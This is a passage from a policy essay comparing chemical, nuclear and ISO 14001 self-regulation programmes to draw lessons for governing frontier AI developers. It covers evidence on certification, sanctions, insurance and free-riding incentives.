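Members were often reluctant to show outsiders what they were doing. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only about a tenth of the plants answered all nine. From 2005 the association required every member to get a certificate from an outside auditor and renew it every three years.

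Two later studies tested whether this worked by comparing the change at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. If accidents fell by the same amount in both groups, for example, that would not be evidence that the certificate worked.

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants.
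- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

One possible reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a well-managed plant can still pollute a lot. The 2014 draft also notes that government regulation had caught up with the programme by 2002. Certification may have had little left to improve, at least on subjects the law already covered.

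Responsible Care does seem to have helped the companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the programme began. A shared code can therefore protect an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. AI companies could get the same benefit from a weak standard, as long as customers and politicians couldn't tell it was weak.

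### INPO: inspections with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its founding chairman said they had realised that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main account of what followed, draws on well over a hundred interviews.

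INPO inspects plants and gives their operators report cards and recommendations. It normally keeps its ratings private, but chief executives have to answer to one another for their results. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one industry figure said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

A bad rating can also cost an operator money. Operators must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to help set premiums, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). If an operator still refuses to improve, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had gone to the agency twice, and that in one case the agency inspected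 the plant and ordered a shutdown.

Rees concluded that INPO had made nuclear power much safer, and later writers mostly agree. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry groups as key to better safety in nuclear power and aviation. But nobody can repeat King and Lenox's test on INPO, because every US nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, which could explain some of the improvement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on badly run plants, but they can't show how many accidents it prevented.

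The operators' common interest also gave them a reason to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. The other operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### ISO 14001: do certified plants pollute less?

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is a standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. It requires a plant to review its practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but sets no limit on pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 takes much the same approach to AI.

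The effect of a voluntary certificate is hard to measure. Suppose certified plants emit 80 tonnes a year on average and others emit 100. The certificate may have caused the gap, or cleaner plants may have been more likely to apply. If the averages were 82 and 102 before any plant was certified, both groups cut their emissions by 2 tonnes and the certificate probably made no difference.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash measured how much time each of nearly 3,700 US facilities spent in breach of environmental regulations. They controlled for the facilities' past records and tried to account for why some sought certification. They found that certified facilities complied better than they would have without certification. Their companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others.

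These methods reduce the selection problem but can't eliminate it. A new manager who cares about pollution might both apply for a certificate and clean up the plant, and the data might not show that the manager, rather than the certificate, caused the cleanup.

Later research is mixed. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) studied makers of transport equipment using an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a plant gets certified but should affect its emissions only through certification. Their results suggest that certification might reduce toxic releases at large firms. An earlier version of the paper, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, lists four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance.

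If ISO 14001 did work better than Responsible Care's certificates, part of the reason may be that it was voluntary. ISO 14001 certification cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per plant, and Potoski and Prakash argue that firms paid because it gave them a good reputation that other firms couldn't share. A plant that volunteers to spend that much may be serious about changing. Responsible Care required all its members to get a certificate, including those that wanted to do as little as possible. By the same reasoning, a certificate could work well for careful AI companies but do little when a government or customer forces it on a reluctant one.

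### The conditions that seem to matter

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care from 2005 | INPO | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The members, with some review by peers from 1996 | Outside auditors | INPO's inspectors, with federal inspectors behind them | Usually outside auditors |
| What can a bad result cost? | Membership, in theory | The certificate | Higher premiums, pressure from other operators, or a shutdown | The certificate |
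| Does one member's accident hurt the others? | Yes | Yes | Yes, severely | Usually not, as members come from many industries |
| Did it work? | Probably for accidents, but not for emissions | No clear effect | Probably, though nobody has measured how much | Perhaps, as studies disagree |

Three programmes are too few to be sure which differences mattered most. The case for each condition also depends on how well it would apply to frontier AI.

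**Outside checks.** *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. It adds that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could improve the rating. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that auditors also need to examine results. King and Lenox could examine results because the law required plants to report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies publish nothing as complete or as easy to compare as those emissions reports.

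**Sanctions.** King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. The Frontier Model Forum has no such penalties, and Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, wants the government to require catastrophe insurance under rules that encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. A careless developer would then pay higher premiums, and the others would have a financial reason to inspect it. But insurers may not be able to cover the worst cases. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that private insurers cover nuclear accidents only up to $500 million, and the government provides a further tier.

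One AI developer's accident could hurt the others too, a prospect Trout calls an "AI Three Mile Island." This gives developers a reason to police each other, but also a reason to let others pay for safety. Suppose an accident would cost five companies $10 billion in total, shared equally. The company that caused it would lose only $2 billion, so it would save money by skipping a $3 billion precaution even if doing so made the accident certain.

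Good intentions would not be enough either, because the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to misjudge a risk. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases it (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

AI companies may also be less exposed to each other's mistakes than nuclear operators are. Government regulation limited competition between power companies, but a business that loses confidence in one chatbot can quickly switch to another. A developer could gain customers from a rival's accident if the public didn't blame the whole industry.

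The chemical industry had regulators too, so their existence alone was not enough. INPO could pass its findings to an agency with its own inspectors and the power to close a plant. An AI standards body would need a similar link to a regulator, which the planned Standards Authority would not have at the start. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, but that it could help build what formal regulation would later need.

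### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. But members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) ran similar equipment under the same regulator, and at least three differences make INPO's success hard to copy in AI.

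There are very few frontier developers. Thomas expects a self-regulatory body for AI to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence, which would make them easy to monitor but hard to punish. A small group also has an advantage because a leading company may care enough about the industry's reputation to pay more than its share of the costs.

AI also changes much faster. A reactor can run for decades, so a lesson from one plant may stay useful at others for years. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and a safeguard that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. Thomas suggests letting small changes to the rules take effect immediately while a government agency keeps the power to reverse them. That would make updating a test faster, but someone would still have to notice that it was out of date.

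The most serious difference is that people understand the hazards of AI less well. Chemical regulators could rank substances by toxicity, and nuclear inspectors knew they were trying to prevent a meltdown. An AI auditor can test for known dangers, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, but a model could pass all those tests and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to check.
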